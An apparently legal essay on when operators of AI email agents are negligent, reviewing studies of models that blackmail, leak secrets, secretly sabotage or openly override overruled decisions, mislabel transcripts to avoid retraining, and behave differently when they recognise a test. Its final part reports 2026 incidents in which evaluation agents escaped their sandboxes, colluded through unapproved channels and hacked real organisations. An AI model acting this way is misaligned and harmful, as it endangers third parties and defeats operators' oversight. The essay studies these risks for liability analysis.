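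The operator is better placed than any researcher to estimate T. The freight company knows how often it changes its software, whether managers discuss such changes by email, and what else is in the mailboxes that M reads. It can also reduce T through the access limit, because M can't threaten to reveal messages it has never seen. So a reasonable inquiry includes examining the company's own office, which requires no technical skill.

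Precautions are rarely perfect. If the access limit prevented only 40 per cent of the expected harm, it would save $400 a year, less than the $500 it costs. But the limit would also stop M from sending a confidential file to the wrong customer, and courts can count every foreseeable risk that a precaution would reduce. Those other risks might justify the limit even when blackmail is very unlikely. The employee would then have to show that her injury was of the same general kind as the risks that justified the limit, which is easier if the risk is misuse of private information than if it is clerical error.

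Under the formula, if a test costs more than the precaution it would inform, a reasonable operator skips the test and takes the precaution. Testing is worthwhile when the next safeguard is expensive, like the reviewer, and the company needs to know whether M's behaviour justifies it.

A company that limited M's access and reasonably went without a reviewer wouldn't be negligent if M found some other way to hurt someone, and the victim would recover nothing from the company. Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties. That's a fair question, but it's about whether the law should require fault, and a better definition of notice wouldn't answer it.

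### Operators too small to test

Many businesses that use agents have nobody who could run a test suite or judge its results, but the law doesn't excuse them on that ground alone. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which appears in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a farmer built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned. His lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had honestly used his own best judgment. The court rejected this test because it would leave "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all".

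A standard that is the same for everyone still takes account of cost. A haulier with two employees might have to pay a consultant $5,000 for a test that a bank's own staff could run in an afternoon, so the haulier would have a better excuse for skipping it. Either would rarely have an excuse for failing to email the vendor or close off a mailbox. An operator that can't find out what an agent might do can give it less access, or not use it.

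Small firms could also share the work. Selbst suggests that governments use tax incentives or legal safe harbours to encourage companies to contribute what they know about AI failures to a public repository. A hauliers' association could likewise test M once and circulate the results to its members, though each member may use M differently.

A more troubling version of this objection is that if every published fault obliges every operator to run another test, the burden soon becomes absurd. Selbst reports a proposal by the law professor W. Nicholson Price that offers a way to set priorities. Doctors could rely on AI without special testing for low-risk recommendations, such as extra monitoring, but would need some validation of the system before relying on it for powerful drugs. They should never follow a recommendation already known to be wrong, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman.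 By analogy, M could book collections untested, but it would need a trial before it wrote to staff with access to their private messages, and nobody should let it send a threat, whatever its test results.

### Clean tests and vague assurances

Suppose the company had tested M a hundred times and seen no threats. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Using 0.03 instead of 0.5 in the invented example reduces the expected loss from $1,000 a year to at most about $60, so the test would have relieved the company of the duty to limit M's access. But one test may not justify that conclusion, because M might have behaved well because it recognised the test, and the developer might have updated M the following week.

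The usual reply is that the law requires a reasonable inquiry, not a correct answer, and the New York buyer won on that ground. The reply is sound for the company but unattractive to the employee, who is no less injured because M passed a trial. A careful court would ask how closely the trial matched M's actual work and whether the company repeated it after updates. It would also hesitate to accept a clean result as a reason to drop a precaution that imposes almost no burden.

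Assurances from the vendor raise a similar difficulty. Selden describes *Jones v. Smith*, in which a lender knew that the borrower and his wife had made a marriage settlement. They told him it covered only her property. When he asked to see it, they said that a relative had it and that asking for it would offend an elderly aunt from whom they hoped to inherit. He lent the money anyway. The settlement did cover the land, but the court held that he had done enough.

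The modern equivalent would be a vendor who says that it has tested M thoroughly but that the results are confidential. The better view is that the freight company couldn't stop inquiring at that point, although *Jones* suggests that it could. The lender had no other way to learn what the settlement said, while the company had M in its own office and could test it.

### Whether it pays not to know

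The last objection is that the company has an incentive not to test. If it tests M and M makes three threats in a hundred runs, the company has actual notice. The report will be in its files, and the employee's lawyer will ask for it. If the company had never tested M, it could have said truthfully that it knew nothing, so a cautious lawyer might advise against the test.

That advice makes sense only where courts require information about the model in use. If courts instead treat operators as knowing what a reasonable test would have shown, a company that did not test is treated as knowing about the three threats too. The judge in the brewer's case described people like Boulnois as having "studiously" avoided obvious inquiries, and he did not accept their ignorance as an excuse.

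Operators still have some incentive not to test. The employee has to prove what a test would have revealed, which is easier when a report exists. In many American states, a jury can also award punitive damages against a defendant that knew of a danger and consciously disregarded it, and such damages are hard to win against a company that merely failed to look.

Legislatures can offset this by rewarding inquiry, as Florida does for hiring. If an employer's background check reveals nothing to suggest an applicant is unsuitable, and the employee later attacks someone, state law presumes that the employer wasn't negligent in hiring him. No such presumption covers AI agents. A similar one could protect an operator that ran a suitable trial and acted on the results, but it shouldn't protect a company that saw three threats in a hundred runs and left M's access unchanged.

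## Whether findings in some models predict the behaviour of others

How much the freight company should have asked about M depends on how much it could already infer from tests on other models. If frontier models share whatever produces blackmail, the 2025 studies were some evidence about M, even though nobody had tested it, but they were very little evidence if the behaviour depends on each developer's training. Researchers in 2025 couldn't tell which was true because they had measured the behaviour without finding its cause. In 2026 they learned more about the cause and found that some developers' newer models no longer blackmailed anyone in the test, while other developers' still did.

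### Where the blackmail came from

In May 2026 Anthropic explained why its Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. The public version is *Teaching Claude why*, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the technical details under the same title.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to act as a helpful assistant, largely by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the blackmail came largely from the pre-trained model and that post-training had failed to remove it. They had also considered whether post-training was rewarding blackmail by accident. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That training was enough for a chatbot, but when the model had access to email and a reason to misbehave, it reverted to what it had learned in pre-training.

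Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction is partly responsible, because the model treats the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. To test this, they trained models on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, none of them about blackmail, and misbehaviour fell. A larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Many businesses rename their agents and might weaken the agents' safety training by doing so, though the finding comes from one test of one model.

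A separate experiment supports the idea that pre-training affects how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several small models from scratch and varied the amount of text about AI behaviour in their training data. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

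Anthropic's researchers studied only Claude, so extending their explanation to Gemini, Qwen or M requires an inference. Other developers probably pre-train on much the same internet text, including the same stories about rogue machines. They probably also added tools to models whose safety training had consisted mostly of chat, although developers publish little about that training. If both guesses are right, it is unsurprising that the 2025 tests found the same weakness in models from every developer tested, just as chatbots were becoming agents.

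Research on models' mistakes counts against the assumption that models from separate companies are independent of each other, though a wrong forecast is very different from a threat. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found strong correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82. It tentatively attributes them to overlapping internet data, similar training on human preferences and similar architecture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

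Models can also behave alike because one learned from another's output. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained a model on records of other models carrying out tasks under harmless instructions. Its rate of leaking confidential material rose from 4.6 per cent to 11.0 per cent with records from Claude, and to 15.5 per cent with records from Gemini. Its blackmail rate stayed near zero. So M's developer could have given M a tendency to leak by training it on a competitor's output, and might not have noticed.

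Anthropic's account also lets the freight company argue that, if post-training can remove the behaviour, models will differ according to how well their developers did that training. Kutasov and colleagues compared training methods on three staged tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice.

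Two developers could therefore both truthfully say they had trained their models against blackmail, and one model might still misbehave five times as often as the other. The freight company learns little from a vendor who answers its question with "we train against that".

### The 2025 test on 2026 models

The best evidence of divergence comes from a 2026 forum post, which did not go through peer review. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* had tested the 2025 blackmail scenario on small models, and in the post the same researchers extended the test to 22 models from nine developers. They ran each condition 100 times, and GPT-4o graded the responses.

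GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmailed anyone, even when the researchers told them that no human would review their actions. Kimi K2.6 resorted to blackmail in 71 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99 per cent. All five are recent models from leading developers, so model age doesn't explain the gap.

Some of the figures provide a rough check on the grading. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91 per cent of these runs, compared with 80 per cent in *Agentic Misalignment*, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 99 per cent, compared with 96. A ten-point difference between two models in such tests may therefore mean nothing, but a 95-point difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

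The effect of instructions varied almost as much as the rates. The researchers added the kind of safety instruction that Lynch's team had used in 2025:

| Model | Blackmail rate | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
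| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |

An operator who knows how an instruction affected one model knows very little about how it will affect another. The calculation in the case for class-wide notice was based on a $50 instruction preventing three injuries in five. The same instruction might prevent nine in ten with V4 Flash and none with DeepSeek Chat. Instructions can also make things worse. In the earlier tests on small models, telling the agent that all strategies were acceptable raised Ministral 8B's rate from 18 to 68 per cent but left Qwen 2.5 7B's at zero.

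One kind of harm does not predict another in the same model either. The researchers ran the leaking and server-room scenarios on ten of the models. Qwen 2.5 7B, which never blackmailed anyone, leaked secrets in 49 per cent of runs. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71 per cent of runs but cancelled the emergency call in only 4 per cent. Even if M's vendor had reported no blackmail in testing, the freight company would have known little about whether M would misuse its mailboxes in other ways.

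The exercise, with about 7,000 graded responses, cost roughly $440 in total, or about six dollars per hundred runs. At that price, the model fees for a trial of M would have been trivial.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes another group's rerun of two of the 2025 scenarios, which had a much more reassuring result. Models from four vendors either refused or ran out of space while refusing. The researchers concluded that the scenarios had been public long enough that all four vendors' training now led models to refuse them. That can't be true of every vendor if the forum post is right about Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. A lawyer could make the problem look solved or nearly universal by choosing which rerun to cite.

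### Thirty-five ordinary workplaces

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on one famous scenario by using 35, set in seven industries, including office administration and sales. In each, an agent doing two or three routine tasks comes across a threat to itself or its goals and an opportunity to do something wrong. The researchers left out the urgent deadlines used in the 2025 scenarios. They tested ten models, running each scenario 25 times per model, so each model's average is based on 875 responses. GPT-5 mini graded the responses, and a human expert who checked 105 of them mostly agreed with its grades.

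Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1 per cent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 54.6 per cent. Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek-R1 came next, at 36.3 and 33.1 per cent. OpenAI's four models ranged from 4.2 to 18.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2 per cent. No two models were vulnerable to the same threats in the same proportions. The misconduct went beyond blackmail to include deceiving the operator and disabling safety controls.

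Zhang and colleagues then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. With both removed, every model's rate fell to between 0 and 1.3 per cent. With only the threat removed, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was still 34.5 per cent, and the rates for GPT-5.4 mini and nano rose slightly. With only the opportunity removed, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash exceeded 10 per cent.

The circumstances in which models misbehave carried over fairly well from one model to another, though the rates of misbehaviour did not. This may be the most useful finding for an operator with an untested model. The freight company couldn't have worked out from AM-Bench whether M was like Claude or like Gemini, but it could have learned that an agent with nothing to exploit is much less likely to do harm, whoever built it. It could also have learned that closing off the private mailboxes would have been a stronger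 precaution than hiding the news of M's replacement.

### Sabotage, fraud and leaks in the summer of 2026

About a year after *Agentic Misalignment*, its first author, Aengus Lynch, looked for new failures with a different team. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor to simulate long jobs, adjusted the scenarios until some model misbehaved, and then ran the finished versions 20 times on each of about a dozen models.

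In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 secretly made an unauthorised backup in 1 of 20. The other ten models did nothing covert in their combined 200 runs. But all twelve sometimes interfered openly, blocking or changing the experiment without permission and then telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.

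In the fraud scenario, a company founder asks the agent to alter records that would expose a payment to himself. Because the user asks for the wrongdoing, this is harmful obedience rather than agentic misbehaviour, but it shows how the ranking of models can change. In another scenario, an agent believes its employer is publishing a misleading safety claim, and the researchers counted how often it sent confidential information outside the company. They also asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an order, and warned them that an accurate label would be used to train models not to refuse in this way. Lynch and colleagues gave those results as percentages of 90 answers, which the last column converts into counts.

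| Model | Covert sabotage (of 20) | Open interference (of 20) | Altered records (of 20) | Outside leaks (of 20) | False labels (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 75 |

Someone who saw only the first column would avoid Gemini, but the last column alone would lead them to avoid Claude. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models from this table because twenty runs are "not enough to rank models by rate". They had also tuned each scenario against particular models, so a low count may mean only that they never found the version that would have made that model misbehave. The labelling transcripts, for instance, all showed a Claude model refusing for reasons that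 other Claude models might be especially inclined to defend.

Even with that warning, the results help the employee if she describes the harm broadly, because every model in the sabotage scenario overrode its operator at least twice in 20 runs. They help the freight company if the harm is covert sabotage, because one model accounted for 11 of the 12 cases.

### Whether relatives are a better guide

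If only findings about a relevantly similar model can give notice about M, the obvious candidate is a model from the same family. The evidence that models in the same family are relevantly similar is mixed.

In AM-Bench, a model's family was a good guide to how often it misbehaved. Both Gemini models misbehaved in more than 50 per cent of runs, all four GPT models in less than 20 per cent and both Claude models in 7 per cent or less. Within families, smaller and older models tended to do worse. GPT-5.4 nano misbehaved in 18.5 per cent of runs, the full-sized GPT-5.4 in 12.5 per cent and the newer GPT-5.5 in 4.2 per cent. A business that buys the cheapest version of a well-tested model should therefore be cautious about relying on the results for the expensive one.

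A model's family was almost useless for predicting its misconduct in a simulation of ordinary trade. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Nobody had designed the setting to provoke misconduct, yet 12.6 per cent of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a proposal to fix prices or a threat, and each of the 13 models sent at least one such email in at least half of its runs. The rates for individual models ran from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent, but the averages for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lay between 11 and 15 per cent. The spread among models within a family was more than four times the spread between families. With only three to five models per family, chance alone could easily have produced larger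 gaps between the family averages.

The studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. About two-thirds of the bad emails in the trading simulation were false statements, and Li and colleagues could confirm intent from the agents' reasoning in only a minority of cases. How often a model gets facts wrong may depend on its size and age, while its reluctance to exploit people may depend more on its developer's safety training. AM-Bench is the closer comparison for the freight company.

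Even within one developer's family of models, behaviour can change considerably over time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 per cent of runs in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 in none a year later, and OpenAI's models improved in much the same way. If M were GPT-5.5, the employee's lawyer would have been badly wrong to predict its behaviour from GPT-4.1's. A court that used family as its test of similarity would have a test that is easy to apply but does not reliably predict behaviour. But if it required evidence about the exact version, operators would rarely have notice, because developers replace versions every few months.

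### An inference about M

Suppose that M belongs to none of these families. The forum post reported blackmail rates of 0, 0, 71, 95 and 99 per cent for recent models from five leading developers. Those rates support saying that M may resort to blackmail under that kind of pressure, but not that it will. The only basis for saying that it probably will is that three of the five models had high rates.

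The freight company may say that such a wide range is no information at all. For deciding on precautions, that is wrong. Learned Hand's formula needs the expected loss, and when the rate is unknown the expected loss depends on the average of the possible rates, however far apart they are. Treating the five developers as a fair sample gives an average of 53 per cent. Put that into the invented example from the last section, where the triggering situation had a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and the loss was $2,000,000:

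0.001 × 0.53 × $2,000,000 = $1,060 a year

The company would still have a duty to impose the $500 limit on M's access, even though it could not say whether M was one of the safe models.

That result is fragile. The five developers tested aren't a random sample, and one more safe model would lower the average to 44 per cent. More seriously, the rates come from a scenario that researchers built to produce blackmail. If M would resort to blackmail only a tenth as often in a real office, the expected loss would be $106, and only the other harms the limit prevents could justify it.

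The range of blackmail rates across models weakens the case for class-wide notice, but it gives the company more reason to ask about M and test it. If every model blackmailed about half the time, a test would only confirm what the company already believed. Real models cluster near the two extremes, so a few dozen runs would probably show which group M belongs to.

A clean result needs careful reading, however. Lynch and colleagues reported *Wilson intervals*, a standard way of showing how far a true rate could lie from a measured one because of chance. When a model misbehaves in none of n runs, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is

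z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96

The upper limit is about 16 per cent for 20 clean runs and about 4 per cent for 100. (The 3 per cent given earlier for 100 clean runs came from a calculation of the upper limit alone.) So a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs might still do it in one run out of seven. Kimi K2.6, with a single case, has an interval of about 1 to 24 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the interval for the ten clean models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's interval is about 34 to 74 per cent, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference between it and the clean models.

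Pooling the results of the ten clean models gives an upper limit of 2 per cent from 200 runs, but that limit applies to their average, and one model could be much worse. The interval also covers only chance variation within one scenario, so it can't show how a model would behave in a different one, or whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test.

The date of M's threat also matters, because this kind of notice can weaken or strengthen over time. In the autumn of 2025, the best known published blackmail rates were between 79 and 96 per cent, and an informed operator would have had good reason to suspect any frontier model. By the summer of 2026, the same operator would have had less reason to suspect a new GPT or Claude model and more reason to suspect a Gemini or DeepSeek one.

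### Warnings about classes of drugs

Drug regulators have long had to decide when findings about some products justify a warning about others. In October 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) directed the makers of all antidepressants to print its most prominent warning, that the drugs could increase suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents. The agency had pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants, involving more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 per cent of patients on a drug had shown such thinking or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent on a placebo, and no patient in the trials had died by suicide.

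The FDA applied the warning to antidepressants that had not been in the trials, including older ones that work by different chemical routes, without waiting to learn the mechanism. The employee could argue that a reasonable operator should have treated the 2025 studies the same way and watched all models closely, because several had shown a dangerous effect and nobody could say which others were free of it.

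The freight company's example is cerivastatin, one of the statins, which lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme and can all occasionally damage muscle. After cerivastatin's launch in 1997, doctors reported a severe and sometimes fatal form of this damage far more often than with other statins. Per prescription, deaths were reported at least 16 times as often as for any other statin. Bayer withdrew the drug in August 2001, but the other statins stayed on sale. The risk differed greatly between statins even though they shared a known mechanism, which no one has yet shown for language models.

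The two cases can be reconciled. Doctors already knew that any statin might injure muscle, and this was true of even the safest ones. That knowledge justified asking patients about muscle pain but not withdrawing every statin, and doctors couldn't have predicted from it that cerivastatin would be so much worse. Similarly, the 2025 studies could justify limiting what any agent can read, but a decision to stop using M would need evidence about M.

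Class warnings also have drawbacks. Prescriptions of antidepressants to young people fell after 2004, and some researchers believe that the warning left depressed adolescents untreated. A company frightened away from AI agents altogether would also lose something, but its loss would be easier to make up than missed treatment. A haulier's staff, for example, could answer its email themselves.

The comparison is weak in ways that favour the freight company. The FDA relied on evidence from patients who took the drugs, while the AI studies used fictional offices. As a regulator, the FDA can also order a warning based on a suspicion, and its warnings reach doctors directly. No agency has put a warning about blackmail on M, so the employee still has to explain why a haulier should have drawn the conclusion without one.

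### When the vendor announces a fix

Suppose that M was a Claude model and that its operator had read Anthropic's announcement before the threat. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had completed the blackmail test without blackmailing anyone. The Next Web (2026), which dates that model to October 2025, reported that Anthropic said it had eliminated the behaviour from its production models. It would seem harsh to hold an operator liable for failing to expect behaviour that its vendor said it had eliminated.

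The announcement deserves some weight, particularly because outsiders have partly confirmed it. The tests described in the forum post found no blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, and AM-Bench put Sonnet 4.6 close to zero across 35 unfamiliar scenarios. An operator of one of these models could reasonably have used a much lower rate in the formula than an operator of an untested model.

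Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, so those models' low scores partly reflect that training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved in 7.0 per cent of its AM-Bench runs. Kutasov and colleagues add that even Opus 4.5's score of zero is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

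A fix should therefore reduce notice only for the harm and the versions it covers. By mid-2026, an operator of Claude Opus 4.8 had good reason not to expect blackmail, but much less reason to trust the model to grade other models' work honestly. The summer study, done partly by Anthropic's own staff, had reported false labels in 67 of 90 answers. If such an agent falsified a safety inspection, the operator could hardly rely on an announcement about blackmail.

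The announcement puts a business still running Claude Opus 4 in a worse position, because the business would have something close to actual notice about its own model. Like the owner of a recalled car who hasn't taken it in for repair, it is using a product whose maker has confirmed the fault, even though a better version is available.

Operators of other companies' models cannot take reassurance from Anthropic's fix, because Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' base models may respond differently to the same methods. But the fix does suggest two questions the freight company could have asked its vendor: whether M's safety training included situations in which M had tools and a motive to misuse them, and whether anyone had tested M in scenarios unlike those used in its training.

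## Whether staged tests give notice of real conduct

Almost every rate in the last section came from an office or market invented by researchers. The freight company could accept that findings about Gemini or DeepSeek apply to M but deny that they apply when M handles a real mailbox. In the best-known test, the researchers wrote the emails, made up the affair and ruled out the milder responses, so the test may show only that people who set out to lead a model into blackmail can do it.

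### Chimpanzees and invented offices

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made this objection in July 2025, a month after *Agentic Misalignment* appeared. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which her trainers took as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what Nim did. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange.

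Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has repeated four old mistakes. It relies on striking anecdotes, and many studies have no hypothesis or proper control condition. Researchers haven't settled what would count as scheming, and they describe results in words like "willing" and "pretending", which imply beliefs and intentions that nobody has demonstrated. As far as the critics could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed. They add that not every criticism applies to every study.

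Their more specific complaint about the blackmail test rests on the distinction between *capability*, whether a model can do something, and *propensity*, whether it tends to. According to the test's own supplementary material, the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Blackmail in those conditions shows that models are capable of it, but reveals "relatively little about their propensity to do so", or about how common such conduct would be in the real world.

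Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. Nobody worries if it wavers between the two. A model that wavers between finishing its task and allowing a shutdown has done much the same thing, yet people cite it as evidence of a threat to humanity. They compare a model in one of these scenarios to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't show what he wants or how he will behave offstage.

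Lynch and colleagues ran the *Agentic Misalignment* scenario without the threat to the model and nearly always saw harmless behaviour, so the complaint about controls has little force against that study. The complaint about contrivance is stronger, and they had conceded much of it themselves. But the comparison with an actor fails once the model has working tools. M's email account was real, unlike an actor's prop gun, so the employee received the threat even if M sent it only because her mailbox read like a thriller.

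Summerfield and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They accept that a capability for harm creates some risk even without a propensity, but they consider that risk smaller because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. The 2025 results count against relying on such instructions, since blackmail still occurred in 37 per cent of runs that included a plain instruction not to exploit private affairs.

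Lynch and colleagues removed the milder options, which probably raised H, the chance in the earlier formula that a model acts harmfully once the triggering situation arises. The critique is a good reason for using lower figures than the published ones, but not for using zero.

It also means the freight company can fairly point out that a manager who looked beyond the headlines in the autumn of 2025 would have found scientists at a government institute saying that the evidence couldn't support strong claims either way. No court would expect a haulier to settle that dispute. But the same scientists wrote that they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. A manager who read them carefully would have been unsure about M, and so would have had a reason to ask the vendor.

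### Models that recognise a test

A model's real conduct could be worse than its conduct in a test, because *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how it acts. The critique relies on the opposite assumption, that real conduct would be milder.

When one group of researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked which came from evaluations, the models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting other conversations isn't the same as recognising one's own situation. They point out that an image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without any knowledge of where its computer is.

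One result from Lynch and colleagues partly avoids this objection. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was a test or real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

If the difference reflects how the model would act in a real office, a test could seriously understate the danger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model takes the scenario for real in a quarter of its runs. The measured rate would be

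0.25 × 55.1% + 0.75 × 6.5% ≈ 19%

which is about a third of the rate in the runs that the model took for real.

The difference may have another explanation. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and didn't control what it believed. A run that was already heading towards blackmail might produce the words "this is real" because they suit the story. Summerfield and colleagues also stress that written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its output. So the figures don't prove that Claude Opus 4 would have blackmailed more people in real use, but given these figures, the freight company can't assume that a model behaves better outside the laboratory than in it.

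The contrived scenario in a staged test probably raises the measured rate of misbehaviour, and a model's awareness that it is being tested probably lowers it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger, and an operator can't fairly count only the one that helps its case.

### Published danger and the first accident

English courts haven't required an earlier accident, though the freight company might say that the danger was only a theory until an agent had blackmailed somebody in a real business. In *Vacwell Engineering v BDH Chemicals*, BDH supplied boron tribromide in glass ampoules labelled "harmful vapour". Scientists at the customer's works were washing the labels off when one ampoule shattered. The chemical reacted with the water and exploded, killing one of the scientists and blowing the roof off the laboratory, according to LawTeacher's *Vacwell Engineering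 Co v BDH Chemicals* (2019).

Mr Justice Rees found BDH negligent in 1969. Its staff had consulted modern reference works, which described the vapour but not the explosion. Older scientific literature did describe the explosion, and the judge held that BDH should have searched it properly. He judged what BDH should have known by what chemists had published, so the customer didn't need to show that an ampoule had exploded before.

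By contrast, the employer in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) wasn't liable. A worker accidentally knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten liquid, which erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal noted that "nobody supposed" it was unsafe for such a cover to go into the bath (judgment on BAILII). Only experiments after the accident revealed the reaction.

The danger in *Vacwell*, unlike the one in *Doughty*, was in print before anyone was hurt. Blackmail by an email agent has been in print since mid-2025, so M's threat is closer to *Vacwell*. That case helps the employee more against M's developer than against the freight company, because the defendant, BDH, supplied the chemical and the plaintiff was the business that used it.

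The analogy also has a scientific limit. Boron tribromide reacts with water in much the same way in a flask as in a sink, but a model may behave differently depending on how many options it has and whether the setting resembles a test.

### The summer of 2026

In 2026, agents attacked real organisations, though the best documented attacks began inside developers' own tests. In the largest of these, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

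OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had set up the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents found ways around both restrictions, shared discoveries through an unapproved channel, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their tasks. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports findings by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents joined the attack.

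OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to tasks the agents couldn't solve. Before the incident, none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unapproved channel. Agents tried riskier and riskier methods rather than give up. Many also reasoned about how the grader would score them and kept going for days after they had the answer, because they wrongly believed the grader would require more.

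Evaluation awareness does not always go with better behaviour, contrary to the usual account. Claude Opus 4 behaved much better in 2025 when it said it was in a test. But OpenAI's agents knew that a grader would score them, and they went further into other people's systems to try to satisfy it. Some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was a real third party outside their task, and carried on. Others refused, and one described the action as "clearly unethical."

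OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Each model had received a fictional scenario and instructions to find a piece of secret text on another machine. The three organisations were real, so in these cases the staged tests were not separate from real conduct.

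Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. It blamed Irregular, an outside firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations, for a configuration error that gave the model internet access, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* Irregular also partnered with Anthropic on the evaluations that led to Anthropic's three incidents. Google also reported unauthorised access during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

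### What a developer's accident tells an operator

The freight company has good reasons to argue that these incidents are weak evidence about M. The developers had asked their agents to hack, and the agents went outside their assigned targets, whereas M's job was to book collections. The developers had also switched off protections that customers normally get. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure in the same evaluation, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT.

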